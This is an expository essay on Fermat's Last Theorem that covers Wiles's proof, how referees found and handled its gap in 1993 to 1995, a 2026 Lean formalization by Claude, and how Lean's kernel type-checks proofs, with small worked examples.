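# Machine checking and human refereeing of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

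## Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles's proof and what it means to formalize it

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when the exponent n is a whole number larger than 2. For n = 2 there are infinitely many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim around 1637 in the margin of his copy of Diophantus's *Arithmetica*, and added that he had a marvellous proof which the margin was too narrow to contain. Nobody has since found such a proof. The number theorist Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but colleagues found a gap in it. He then completed the first correct proof with his former student Richard Taylor. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in May 1995 as two papers, one by Wiles and one by Taylor and Wiles, together referred to here as the 1995 proof.

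In August 2026 Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, wrote a version of the same argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof line by line. Rewriting a mathematical argument this way is called formalization. Experts had by then accepted the original argument for thirty-one years. Anthropic published the Lean proof on 4 September 2026.

Before Wiles, mathematicians had proved the theorem only for particular exponents or classes of exponents. According to a chronology in MIT course notes, Fermat proved the case n = 4, and Euler proved n = 3 in 1753, with an error that later readers could fix. In 1847 Ernst Kummer proved the theorem for a large class of prime exponents, the "regular" primes. Ten years later he treated the three remaining exponents below 100 (37, 59 and 67), but his proof had gaps that Harry Vandiver filled in 1926.

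### The argument in outline

Wiles argued by contradiction, showing that a counterexample to Fermat's claim would give rise to an object that cannot exist. Any exponent n above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime. If n = mk, then aⁿ = (aᵐ)ᵏ, so a solution for n gives a solution for k, and it is enough to rule out solutions for 4 and the odd primes. The cases 3 and 4 had already been proved, so the argument can start from a supposed solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5.

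An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation y² = f(x), where f is a cubic polynomial with three different roots, together with one extra point "at infinity". There is a rule for adding its points, under which three points on a line sum to zero. In 1985 Gerhard Frey observed that a counterexample would yield a very strange curve of this kind, now known as the Frey curve:

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

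Its roots are 0, aᵖ and −bᵖ. The distances between them are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ, and since aᵖ + bᵖ equals cᵖ by hypothesis, all of these distances are perfect pth powers. This matters because the primes dividing the distances are the ones at which the curve degenerates: modulo such a prime, two roots become equal. (The curve then has "bad reduction" at that prime. If at worst two of the three roots ever coincide, the curve is "semistable", and the Frey curve is, once one has arranged a, b and c suitably.)

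The strangeness shows in the curve's p-division points, the points for which adding p copies gives zero. There are p² of them, and they form a two-dimensional grid modulo p. Their coordinates are algebraic numbers, so every symmetry of the algebraic numbers permutes them, acting as a 2×2 matrix with entries modulo p. The curve's mod p Galois representation assigns to each symmetry its matrix. Faltings (1995) explains in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R.Taylor and A.Wiles* that the Frey curve's p-division points behave as if the curve had good reduction at every prime greater than 2. No semistable curve over the rational numbers can have that property, but showing this directly is too difficult, so the proof uses modular forms instead.

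A modular form (of weight 2, the only kind needed here) is a function f on the upper half of the complex plane that satisfies the symmetry condition f((rτ + s)/(tτ + u)) = (tτ + u)² f(τ) for all whole numbers r, s, t, u with ru − st = 1 and t divisible by a fixed number N, the level of the form. The forms in question are cusp forms, which have a series expansion with no constant term and with coefficients λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on. An elliptic curve is modular if there is such a form for which the curve has q − λ_q solutions modulo q for every prime q, with finitely many exceptions. For example, y² = x³ − x has seven solutions modulo 5, so λ₅ should be 5 − 7 = −2. There is a form of level 32 with this fifth coefficient, and it gives the right count at the other odd primes too. According to a conjecture that grew out of the work of Goro Shimura and Yutaka Taniyama in the 1950s and 1960s, every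 elliptic curve over the rational numbers is modular.

The contradiction now takes four steps.

1. By work of Barry Mazur from the 1970s, the Frey curve's mod p representation is irreducible, which means that no line in the grid of p-division points stays in place under all the symmetries.
2. By Wiles's theorem, every semistable elliptic curve is modular, so the Frey curve has a modular form. The level of this form is the product of the primes dividing abc, which may be enormous.
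3. Kenneth Ribet proved in 1986 that one can lower the level without changing the mod p representation, by removing primes at which the p-division points show no sign of bad reduction. For the Frey curve these are all the odd primes, precisely because the distances between its roots are pth powers. What remains is a form of level 2.
4. There are no cusp forms of weight 2 and level 2. A short calculation shows it.

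So the Frey curve does not exist, and neither does the counterexample.

Only one of these steps, the modularity of semistable curves, was new in 1995. Wiles (1995), in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, recalls that he began work in the late summer of 1986, as soon as he learned of Ribet's result, and that his first real breakthrough was to start from the prime 3. A theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell shows that the mod 3 representation of an elliptic curve, if irreducible, comes from a modular form. Their methods work here because the invertible 2×2 matrices modulo 3, up to scaling, form the same group as the permutations of four objects, and this group is "solvable" in the technical sense the methods require. The corresponding groups for the prime 5 and all larger primes are not solvable.

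Information modulo 3 is much weaker than information about the curve itself, and the core of the 1995 proof is the passage from one to the other, called modularity lifting. Wiles compared two rings. A ring R encodes all the representations that agree with the given one modulo 3 and satisfy certain conditions, which the curve's own representation is known to meet. A ring T, a Hecke algebra, encodes those among them that come from modular forms. There is a natural map from R onto T, and Wiles, with Taylor, proved that it is an isomorphism, a result known as R = T. It follows that every representation of the permitted kind, including the curve's, comes from a modular form.

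This argument cannot start when the mod 3 representation is reducible. For that case, Wiles found a second semistable curve with the same mod 5 representation as the first and an irreducible mod 3 representation. The second curve is modular by the argument just given, so the shared mod 5 representation is modular. Lifting from 5 instead of 3 then shows that the original curve is modular.

### What a formal proof has to contain

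The two papers of 1995 fill 129 pages of the *Annals* and cite a large literature, including the theorems of Mazur, Langlands, Tunnell and Ribet. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a former student of Taylor's, estimates in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (2026) that the proof written out in full would take about 2,000 to 3,000 pages. The two papers themselves also leave much to the reader. In *Is Wolfram and Cook's (2, 5) Turing machine really universal?* (2012), the mathematician Timothy Chow remarked that by the standards of a young undergraduate there are "enormous leaps and gaps in the proof". He did not mean that the proof is defective, since a research paper gives the detail that other experts need.

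A proof assistant is a program that checks definitions, statements and proofs written in a formal language. It verifies that each step of a proof follows from the axioms, or from earlier results, by fixed rules of logic. One such program is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks whether a finished proof is valid. Lean itself contains little mathematics, so its users mostly build on Mathlib, a community library that by 2024 covered most of a typical undergraduate mathematics degree and some graduate material.

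One step near the start of the argument shows the difference. Buzzard (2024), in *On the ingredients for Fermat*, says of a supposed counterexample that one can assume a, b and c to be pairwise coprime, and his whole justification is "divide out common factors". That is enough for any mathematician. Spelled out, it goes roughly as follows:

- Let d be the greatest common divisor of a and b, and write a = da′ and b = db′, where a′ and b′ have no common factor.
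- Then cᵖ = dᵖ(a′ᵖ + b′ᵖ), so dᵖ divides cᵖ. It has to follow that d divides c. This is true, but it is a separate lemma, which one can derive from unique factorization into primes.
- Write c = dc′ and cancel dᵖ. Cancelling requires dᵖ ≠ 0, which holds because a ≠ 0. The result is a′ᵖ + b′ᵖ = c′ᵖ, and a′, b′ and c′ are nonzero because a, b and c are.
- So far only a′ and b′ are known to be coprime. If a prime divided both a′ and c′, it would divide c′ᵖ − a′ᵖ = b′ᵖ and therefore b′, which is impossible. The same argument works for b′ and c′.

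None of this is difficult, and Mathlib already contains the general lemmas, but a person or program must supply each of these facts before Lean will accept the step. Buzzard next assumes that b is the even number of the three. If c is even, he replaces (a, b, c) by (a, −c, −b), so the proof of a theorem about positive numbers already uses negative numbers. The *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the working plan of Buzzard's project, compares the task to explaining the proof to Diophantus, for whom one would first have to invent zero and the negative numbers.

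The citations take far more work to formalize than the small steps. Wiles could cite Langlands and Tunnell for their theorem, but a formal proof must either include a proof of it or state it explicitly as an assumption. Stating many of the results also requires first defining the objects they are about. In April 2026 Buzzard listed several definitions that a full proof would need but Mathlib lacked, including automorphic forms for 2×2 matrix groups, and called such missing definitions a serious bottleneck.

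### From the first proposals to the Lean proof

In November 1994, before the proof was published, Zdzislaw Meglicki (1994) suggested in a mailing-list post, *Wiles' proof of the Fermat Theorem*, that it would make an ideal "Holy Grail" for QED, a proposed computer system for verified mathematics. About a decade after the 1995 proof, the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed formalizing it, according to Anthropic's announcement. The theorem was also on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 formalization challenges, and it eventually became the last item without a formal proof.

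Sustained work began with Buzzard's project at Imperial College London. The EPSRC, a British public research funder, supports it from October 2024 to September 2029 with about £1 million. Buzzard's stated aim was to reduce the theorem to results published by the end of 1989, and he did not promise a complete proof. Roughly speaking, he would formalize the 1995 papers but not the work they cite. He planned to take a more modern route, which Taylor had planned for him, rather than follow those papers closely. This route avoids both Ribet's theorem and the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. The project was also meant to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to produce a document in which people could explore the proof.

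In his April 2026 talk, Buzzard said he could not really see a path to formalizing everything by 2029. He challenged those who expected AI to do it to begin with Mazur's theorem, whose proof is a 150-page paper. Claude started its run on 7 August. By 11 August it had proved the case of Mazur's theorem that the argument needs, and on 17 August it finished the whole proof. Dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel, with almost no mathematical input from people.

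Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the result contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. Mathlib had 2.25 million lines in April, after eight and a half years. The Lean proof builds on Mathlib and adapts 106 files from Buzzard's project and from an earlier formalization of Kummer's result for regular primes. It needs the earlier formalization because, as Buzzard notes on his blog Xena in *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it* (2026), the new argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards. The smaller odd primes are all regular, so the older formalization covers them.

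The Lean proof takes the classical route through Mazur, Langlands–Tunnell, R = T and Ribet, but it is modeled directly on a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor rather than transcribed from the *Annals* papers. It proves the older theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires.

People were already disputing whether this was worth doing in 1994. Lyle Burkhead asked on the same mailing list what it would demonstrate to spend twenty years and millions of dollars verifying something "already known to be true". In *Re: The Fermat-Wiles Theorem* (1994), Meglicki answered that Wiles had missed a mistake in his first proof, so one could hardly be sure that the next contained no subtle error. Burkhead's premise has since gained support. Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had been 99.9% sure of the proof and that most number theorists were 100% sure. In his view,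 the Lean proof mathematically "tells us essentially nothing". Yet in his survey *Potential modularity* (2011), he reported that many mathematicians had read and verified the proof of modularity lifting, but admitted that he had not checked the details of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which the argument also depends. If specialists are right to accept a proof without each checking every part, it is unclear what a mechanical check can add.

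## How human referees checked Wiles's proof, 1993 to 1995

Journals keep refereeing confidential, so for most theorems outsiders don't learn what the referees did. Wiles's proof is an exception because several of the people who dealt with a serious gap in its first version later described what happened.

### From the lectures to the referees

Number theorists had reason to be wary of announced proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, a prize founded in 1908 drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year. *From Fermat to Wiles* (Kleiner, 2000) recounts that Yoichi Miyaoka, a professional mathematician, announced a proof in 1988 and that Faltings found an error in it two months later.

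Wiles worked in secret until January 1993, when he told Nick Katz, a Princeton colleague and an expert in the techniques he was using. So that Katz could check the argument without attracting attention, Wiles presented it as a graduate course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves". The students, who did not know what the calculations were for, drifted away within weeks, leaving only Katz. The course turned up no errors, but Katz admits in the documentary *The Proof* (transcript published by PBS) that he and Wiles "completely missed" the proof's one serious error.

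From 21 to 23 June 1993 Wiles gave three lectures at the Newton Institute in Cambridge and ended the last one with Fermat's Last Theorem on the blackboard. One part of the argument, the switch from the prime 3 to the prime 5, was about a month old. Within hours Ribet e-mailed colleagues a summary, *announcement of Taniyama conjecture* (Ribet 1993), noting that the method drew on work by "lots and lots of people". Experts could judge the strategy from the lectures, but hardly the details, and there was no public manuscript.

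Wiles submitted a 200-page paper to the journal *Inventiones Mathematicae*. According to Simon Singh's book *Fermat's Enigma* (1997), the editor handling it was Barry Mazur, whose theorem the proof uses. Kleiner reports that the journal appointed six referees, where one to three is normal. According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke*, the editor divided the manuscript among them, and Katz checked his part with a French colleague, Luc Illusie.

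Katz did nothing in July and August but read the proof line by line. Almost every day he e-mailed Wiles one or two questions about lines that seemed wrong or that he could not follow. The referees found many errors, most of which Wiles corrected quickly. Late in August Katz asked about a step in the part that extended a method of Matthias Flach and Victor Kolyvagin. Wiles faxed an answer and then a second one, but neither satisfied Katz. By the end of September Wiles knew that the construction in that part had a real problem.

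Wiles writes in his introduction that questions from Katz and Illusie led him to discover the problem himself, though histories usually say that Katz found the error. Katz did not have to refute the step or produce a counterexample. He only had to keep saying that he was not convinced, and Wiles then had to supply an argument, which he found he could not do. It also seems to matter that Katz had sat through the same material in the spring without noticing anything wrong. Someone listening to a lecture can accept a step because it sounds like steps that have worked before, but as a referee Katz made it a rule to ask about every line he could not justify.

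Few people knew of the gap at first. On 4 December 1993, after months of rumours, Wiles stated publicly that reviewers had found several problems and that he had settled most of them, but that one in particular remained. He expected to finish soon, using the ideas from his lectures.

### The bound that was missing

To prove that R = T, Wiles had to show that R, the ring of permitted representations, is no bigger than the Hecke ring T. Rubin and Silverberg's *A Report on Wiles' Cambridge Lectures* explains how he reduced this to a counting problem.

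Fix one modular form f of the right kind. It determines a map from T to a ring O of p-adic integers (or a finite extension of them), and therefore also a map from R to O. Let P be the kernel of the map from R, the set of elements that it sends to zero. The quotient P/P² describes the first-order ways of deforming the representation that belongs to f. On the modular side, an ideal η in O measures the congruences between f and other modular forms. If there are none, O/η has a single element, and closer congruences make it larger. Writing # for the number of elements, Wiles proved that

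if #(P/P²) ≤ #(O/η) < ∞, then R = T.

The opposite inequality always holds, so only an upper bound on the size of P/P² is needed. Roughly, if the representation has no more first-order deformations than congruences between modular forms can account for, then every deformation that R describes is modular. The gap did not affect this criterion, whose proof uses only commutative algebra. Wiles found the key to that proof in the spring of 1991 and regarded it as the turning point of the whole work.

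The group dual to P/P² is a Selmer group. Its elements are classes in Galois cohomology that satisfy a prescribed condition at every prime. Galois cohomology is a way of attaching groups to the action of the symmetries of the algebraic numbers. The remaining task was therefore to show that this Selmer group is not too big.

Kolyvagin had introduced a technique for this in the late 1980s. One pairs a class in the Selmer group with a class on a dual side, prime by prime, and by a general law the results add up to zero. If one can construct a class on the dual side and knows how it behaves at each prime, the law gives a linear condition that every element of the Selmer group must satisfy. Enough of these conditions force the group to be small. An Euler system supplies such classes, one for each of infinitely many finite sets of primes, with a fixed relation between the class for a set and the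 class for the same set with one more prime.

Flach had constructed the first layer, the classes for sets that contain just one prime, but Wiles needed more. *On the adjoint Selmer groups of semi-stable elliptic curves* (Kim, 2024) states Flach's result in the simplest case: under certain hypotheses on a modular elliptic curve, multiplying any element of its Selmer group by a particular whole number, the modular degree, gives zero. This bounds the exponent of the group, but the criterion for R = T requires a bound on its order, the number of elements. For example, nine times any element is zero in the group of integers modulo 9, which has 9 elements, but also in the group of pairs of these integers, which has 81, and in the group of triples, which has 729.

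To get from one to the other, Wiles needed classes for sets of two, three and more primes, all fitting together. By the autumn of 1992, he believed he had built them from functions on modular curves whose zeros and poles lie only at certain exceptional points called cusps. Katz and Illusie questioned this construction, and Wiles came to regard it as "incomplete and possibly flawed".

The gap affected only some of the announced theorems, and Rubin and Silverberg, whose report went to press that December, could already list which ones depended on the missing bound. One theorem that did not depend on it showed that infinitely many more elliptic curves are modular, the first such result for curves that do not become equivalent over the complex numbers. But those curves are not semistable, so the result does not help prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

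Later work suggests that the gap was more than an omission that a more patient author could have filled in. *Iwasawa theory for the symmetric square of a modular form* (2015) contains an Euler system for closely related representations, but the relation between its classes includes an extra factor. *An Euler system for the adjoint of a modular form* (2023) explains that this factor vanishes in precisely the untwisted case, so the classes give no information about the Selmer group Wiles was interested in. The 2023 paper uses a different construction and obtains a bound that is correct up to powers of p. That is still too weak for Wiles's criterion, because the numbers it compares are themselves powers of p.

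Kim, in a version dated October 2026, returns to Flach's classes and extends them to a related structure called a Stark system. The Stark system determines the size of the Selmer group up to one constant. Showing that p does not divide this constant is equivalent to proving R = T in the basic case, so Kim does not claim a new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He does report that, for the so-called ordinary primes, R = T follows from another recent Euler system. Katz's question had raised a problem that specialists worked on for about three decades, and more detail in the manuscript would not have answered it in 1993.

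### How Taylor and Wiles got around it

Wiles spent the autumn of 1993 trying modifications of the construction. His colleague Peter Sarnak compared this to fitting a carpet that is larger than the room, where pressing down one corner makes another pop up. Taylor joined him in January 1994. They tried to repair the Euler system, then tried a new argument with the prime 2, and by the end of August they were stuck on that as well. Taylor still thought they might be able to repair the Euler system. According to the University of St Andrews' *Fermat's last theorem*, Wiles agreed to a last attempt mainly to convince Taylor it would not work.

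On 19 September 1994, while he was trying to pin down exactly what was wrong, Wiles saw how to complete an approach he had dropped in the summer of 1991, when he learned of Flach's work. That older approach did give the right bound on the Selmer group, but only on the assumption that the Hecke ring T at the lowest possible level is a complete intersection. This means that one can write T as a ring of power series in r variables over O, divided by exactly r equations:

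T ≅ Ox₁, …, xᵣ / (f₁, …, fᵣ)

Taylor and Wiles proved the assumption. In outline, their argument runs as follows.

1. For each n, choose r auxiliary primes q that leave remainder 1 on division by pⁿ and satisfy some further conditions. Allow the representations to ramify at these primes too, which gives a larger Hecke ring Tₙ. The number r does not depend on n.
2. A calculation in Galois cohomology shows that r generators are enough for each Tₙ, as many as there are auxiliary primes.
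3. Each auxiliary prime also contributes a cyclic group of order at least pⁿ that acts on Tₙ. The ring is free over the group ring of these groups, roughly in the sense in which a vector space has a basis, and one recovers T by making the groups act trivially.
4. As n grows, the group rings come closer and closer to a power series ring in r variables. There are no natural maps between the different Tₙ, but since at each finite stage there are only finitely many possibilities, one can select a compatible sequence and glue it together. The result is itself a power series ring in r variables. Making the groups act trivially imposes r equations, and what is left is T.

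Once the assumption is proved, the old estimates bound the Selmer group, and the criterion gives R = T at the lowest level. Wiles already had an inductive argument that extends this result to the higher levels.

Wiles had already come across much of what he needed. He had noticed the special auxiliary primes in the autumn of 1992 while working on the Euler system. At the Cambridge conference, Ehud de Shalit had told him about a result for primes of this kind, which step 3 turned out to require. In February 1994 Henri Darmon encouraged him to explain the old argument, and in a lecture at Princeton Wiles switched to the special primes "almost unconsciously", but he still did not think of going back to that approach.

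Faltings observed that Taylor and Wiles circumvent the gap rather than close it. This helped the people checking the new version, because they did not have to decide whether the Euler system was sound, and the joint paper that replaced it takes up only 20 pages of the *Annals*. According to a published review of Wiles's paper, reproduced on the course page for *Math 252*, the final proof is "very close to the original outline" of his lectures.

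The second round of checking is less well documented than the first. On 6 October Wiles asked three colleagues, including Faltings, to review the new argument, and he submitted both papers later that month. According to excerpts in the mailing-list post *NYT on Fermat Proof* (1995), the *New York Times* reported on 31 January 1995 that readers of the unpublished revision considered the theorem proved. Faltings simplified the new argument, and Taylor and Wiles explain his simplification in an appendix. Another reader, Hendrik Lenstra, noticed that the algebraic criterion holds for a wider class of rings than Wiles had assumed. Simplifying or generalizing an argument is fairly good evidence of having understood it, and I think it is better evidence than a referee's report that merely recommends publication.

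### What the referees took on trust

The 1995 papers rely on earlier theorems that their referees did not have to prove again. Ribet's had appeared in 1990, and those of Mazur, Langlands and Tunnell around 1980 or earlier. Each had been refereed, and other number theorists had used them for years. Refereeing would be impossible if every referee had to re-derive the cited literature, since that literature cites earlier work in turn. Few people would have been competent to do it anyway, because the Langlands–Tunnell theorem belongs to a different specialty from most of Wiles's paper, with its own methods.

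What a referee does have to check is whether the cited theorem says what the new proof needs. With Langlands and Tunnell this takes some work. Their theorem is about representations by matrices of complex numbers, and as originally stated it produces an object called an automorphic representation. Wiles needed a modular form of weight 2 that matches a representation modulo 3. Rubin and Silverberg spell out the passage:

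- The 2×2 matrices modulo 3 lift to matrices with entries in Z[√−2], which are complex numbers. This turns the mod 3 representation into a complex one, to which the theorem applies.
- By standard techniques, the automorphic representation corresponds to a cusp form g, but of weight 1.
- There is another form E of weight 1 whose constant term is 1 and whose other coefficients are all multiples of 6. The product gE has weight 2, and multiplying by E does not change the coefficients of g modulo 3.
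- A further lemma replaces gE by a form with the same coefficients, modulo a prime above 3, that also has the algebraic properties the definition of modularity requires.

Wiles deals with all this in his introduction by calling the versions he needs "straightforward deductions". A referee who knows the subject can confirm that in a few minutes, without opening Langlands's book. But this checks only the deductions, not the theorem they start from, so the referee would not find out if that theorem were false.

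In *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (2010), Christian Geist, Benedikt Löwe and Bart Van Kerkhove ask how far mathematicians can rely on refereed results that they have not checked themselves. Line Edslev Andersen interviewed mathematicians about how they referee, and in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (2020) she examines the gaps that authors leave on purpose. She concludes that refereeing limits the number of certain kinds of gap in published proofs, but not that it removes them. Katz's two months of full-time reading are a poor guide to refereeing in general, because few papers get six referees and few referees spend that long on a paper.

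Splitting the manuscript also has a drawback. Someone must compare the parts to make sure that when one chapter uses a result proved in another, the hypotheses match exactly. Wiles and his closest readers could do this, but a referee with only one-sixth of the paper could not.

### Checking by later use

Publication brought in many more readers. In 1995 Boston University held a ten-day conference on the proof, and the resulting book was meant to make the material accessible to graduate students. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor wrote the 150-page exposition that Claude later followed. MathSciNet lists a second version as "corrected and updated", so it needed checking too. Anyone writing such a text has to reconstruct each step in their own words, which tends to expose steps that nobody can reconstruct.

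Other mathematicians tested the method by extending it. Wiles's modularity theorem for the prime 3 had restrictive hypotheses, among them that the curve have good or only mildly bad ("multiplicative") reduction at 3. Removing them required knowing exactly where the proof used them. Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Diamond and Taylor completed this work, announcing in 1999 that every elliptic curve over the rational numbers is modular and publishing their paper in 2001. If R = T had been false in some case, people working this closely with it would have had a good chance of finding a contradiction.

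Later proofs take partly different routes. Jean-Pierre Serre conjectured that every irreducible mod p representation with odd determinant comes from a modular form. Wiles wrote in 1995 that very little was known about this conjecture, and Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger published a proof in 2009. Their theorem can be applied directly to the p-division points of the Frey curve, without first proving the curve itself modular. Their proof does not independently confirm Wiles's, however, because it also uses modularity lifting theorems that descend from the work of Taylor and Wiles. The same caution applies to the recent Euler systems. Kim points out that one of them uses R = T, so it cannot serve as evidence for R = T, but the one that yields R = T as a consequence can.

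Experts seem to be good at finding errors where an argument attempts something new. In three attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, a competent reader knew where the difficulty had to lie and found the error by looking there. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé presented a supposed proof to the Paris Academy, and Joseph Liouville immediately objected that it assumed a familiar property of whole numbers carries over to a larger system of numbers. Experts found Miyaoka's error in two months, and a referee reading Wiles's manuscript line by line found its error in about the same time.

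Errors in proofs of true statements can last much longer. Kleiner notes that nobody at the time noticed the gap in Euler's proof for exponent 3, and the gaps that Vandiver filled in Kummer's work had stood for almost seventy years. Later use of the results would not have exposed these gaps, because the results were true and could not lead to false conclusions.

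## What Lean's kernel checks

Lean's kernel accepts a theorem only with a complete derivation, which it checks by a procedure that a person can follow by hand on small examples. Whether the theorem is plausible or useful does not affect the check. A formal version of Euler's or Kummer's proof, with its gap, would have failed in Lean at once, even though the theorem was true.

### Statements as types

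Programming languages sort data into types to catch mistakes early. If a function takes a whole number and a programmer gives it text, the type checker reports an error without running the program. Lean works the same way. The expressions of its core language are called terms. *The Type System*, in the Lean Language Reference, suggests thinking of a type as a set and a term as an element of that set. For example, 7 is a term of type Nat, the natural numbers. The notation e : T means e has type T.

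Lean is suitable for mathematics because its types can also express statements. *Construction-Verification* (2026), which presents a benchmark for applied mathematics in Lean, explains that a proposition is a type, a proof of it is a term of that type, and verifying the proof means checking the term's type. Logicians call this "propositions as types" or the Curry–Howard correspondence, and under it a false proposition is a type with no terms.

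The logical words translate as follows:

- A proof of "p and q" is a pair that consists of a proof of p and a proof of q.
- A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q.
- A proof of "for every n, P(n)" is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof of P(n). The type of the result depends on the input, so logicians speak of dependent types.
- "Not p" means "p implies False", where False is a type that has no terms by definition.

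In Lean, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a function. It takes as input numbers a, b, c and n, proofs that a, b and c are positive and that n is greater than 2, and a proof that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. It returns a term of type False. The function can never be run, because the last input doesn't exist. Wiles's argument has the same structure, since it assumes that a solution exists and derives a contradiction.

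### A small theorem in full

Take the theorem that "p and q" implies "q and p". In Lean one can write it like this:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

`Prop` is the type of propositions, and ∧ means "and". The first line, up to `:=`, states the theorem. The text after `by` is a script of tactics, which are commands for building a proof. The tactic `intro h` assumes p ∧ q and names the assumption h. `constructor` splits the goal q ∧ p into two goals, q and p. The last two lines prove q from the right half of h and p from the left half.

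The kernel does not process this script. Lean runs the script first, and the result is a term:

```lean
fun (p q : Prop) (h : And p q) =>
  @And.intro q p (@And.right p q h) (@And.left p q h)
```

Here `fun` introduces a function, `And p q` is the long form of p ∧ q, and the sign @ only means that the term spells out arguments that Lean usually hides. The term uses three constants from Lean's basic library, with these types:

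```lean
And.intro : ∀ (a b : Prop), a → b → And a b
And.left  : ∀ (a b : Prop), And a b → a
And.right : ∀ (a b : Prop), And a b → b
```

Almost all the work falls to the rule for applying a function. If f has the type "for every x of type A, B(x)", and e has type A, then f e has type B(e). The kernel first confirms that the statement is a well-formed proposition and then works out the type of the term:

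1. The variable h has type And p q, because the function declares it so.
2. `And.right p q` expects an argument of type And p q. It receives h, which has that type, so the result has type q.
3. In the same way, `And.left p q h` has type p.
4. `And.intro q p` has type q → p → And q p, which one gets by writing q for a and p for b. It expects a proof of q followed by a proof of p. The terms from steps 2 and 3 have these types, in this order, so the result has type And q p.
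5. The whole function therefore has type ∀ (p q : Prop), And p q → And q p.

Finally the kernel compares this type with the statement of the theorem. They are the same expression, so the kernel accepts the proof.

Now suppose the author puts the two halves in the wrong order:

```lean
  @And.intro q p (@And.left p q h) (@And.right p q h)
```

`And.intro q p` still takes a proof of q first, but `And.left p q h` has type p. The term would be correct only if p and q were the same type. They are different variables with no definitions to unfold, so the comparison fails and the kernel rejects the term. The assumption h contains a proof of q, but the kernel does not search for it.

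The author might try to repair this by changing the labels as well:

```lean
  @And.intro p q (@And.left p q h) (@And.right p q h)
```

Every application is now correct, but the term has type `And p q → And p q`. It proves a different, even more trivial theorem, so the kernel rejects it in the final comparison with the statement. In practice, the elaborator, the part of Lean that turns source text into terms, would report an error first. The kernel repeats the check so that a mistake in the elaborator does not make Lean accept an incorrect proof.

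A gap in a proof, unlike either of these errors, is a place where the term needs an argument of a certain type and the author has none. The step that Katz questioned in 1993 would have been such a gap. An author can fill a gap provisionally with `sorry`, but Lean records that as an extra axiom.

### From one theorem to many

The kernel checks a development with many thousands of theorems in the same way, one declaration at a time. It keeps an environment, which is a list of all the constants it has accepted and their types. When a theorem passes, the kernel adds its name and type to the list. A later proof can then use the theorem by name, just as the proof of `swap` uses `And.left`, and the kernel looks up the type without rechecking the earlier proof. For a definition, the environment also stores an equation between the new name and what it stands for. The kernel adds an axiom to the list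 with a type but no proof, and the Lean proof relies on three axioms.

In Lean, a theorem with hypotheses is a function that takes each hypothesis as an input. Anyone applying the theorem must supply a term of the right type for each one, and the kernel checks the types every time. Nobody has to compare hypotheses by hand, as someone had to with Wiles's divided manuscript. The same applies to old results such as the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. If a formal proof needs a version that is a "straightforward deduction" from the one in the environment, it must contain that deduction.

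### Checking by computation

Two types can agree even if they are not the same string of symbols. The standard example is a theorem of arithmetic:

```lean
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The constant `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves a = a for any a, such as 4 = 4. The conversion rule lets it also prove the theorem 2 + 2 = 4. Under this rule, as given in *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025), if e has type α, and α is definitionally equal to β, then e also has type β. Roughly, two expressions are definitionally equal (written ≡) if unfolding definitions and computing gives the same result for both.

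Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and a successor operation suc, so that 2 is suc (suc 0). Two equations define addition:

a + 0 ≡ a
a + suc n ≡ suc (a + n)

With these the kernel can calculate:

2 + 2 ≡ 2 + suc (suc 0)
≡ suc (2 + suc 0)
≡ suc (suc (2 + 0))
≡ suc (suc 2)
≡ 4

The kernel reduces 2 + 2 to 4, so the type `2 + 2 = 4` is definitionally equal to `4 = 4`, and `rfl` proves it. If the theorem were `2 + 2 = 5`, the two sides would reduce to 4 and 5, and the kernel would reject the proof.

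Counting in successors is far too slow for large numbers. When both arguments are concrete numbers, the kernel instead uses ordinary computer arithmetic for about fifteen built-in operations, including addition and multiplication, according to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026), which describes a second Lean kernel. The kernel can also confirm 3² + 4² = 5² this way.

Computation can prove only some statements, however. For a variable n, the equation n + 0 = n holds by definition. The equation 0 + n = n is also true, but neither of the two defining equations applies to it, because n is neither 0 nor written as a successor. The calculation stops at the first step, and the author has to prove the equation by induction. Fermat's Last Theorem is about infinitely many cases, so calculating individual ones cannot prove it.

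When the kernel compares two complicated expressions, it must decide which definitions to unfold and when. According to Carneiro, it first tests whether the expressions are identical or whether it has already found them equal. If both apply the same definition, it compares the arguments. If that fails, it unfolds a definition and tries again. A poor order of steps can make a comparison impractically long, and Carneiro describes the worst case as "galactically large".

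No program can decide definitional equality in every case. Broekhoff gives an example using a Turing machine, an idealized computer. A function unfolds one step at a time while the machine runs and returns a fixed value if the machine halts. (The function can unfold forever only under a false assumption, but the rules allow a proof to make one.) A program that could always tell whether the function is definitionally equal to that value could also tell whether any given machine ever halts, which Turing proved impossible.

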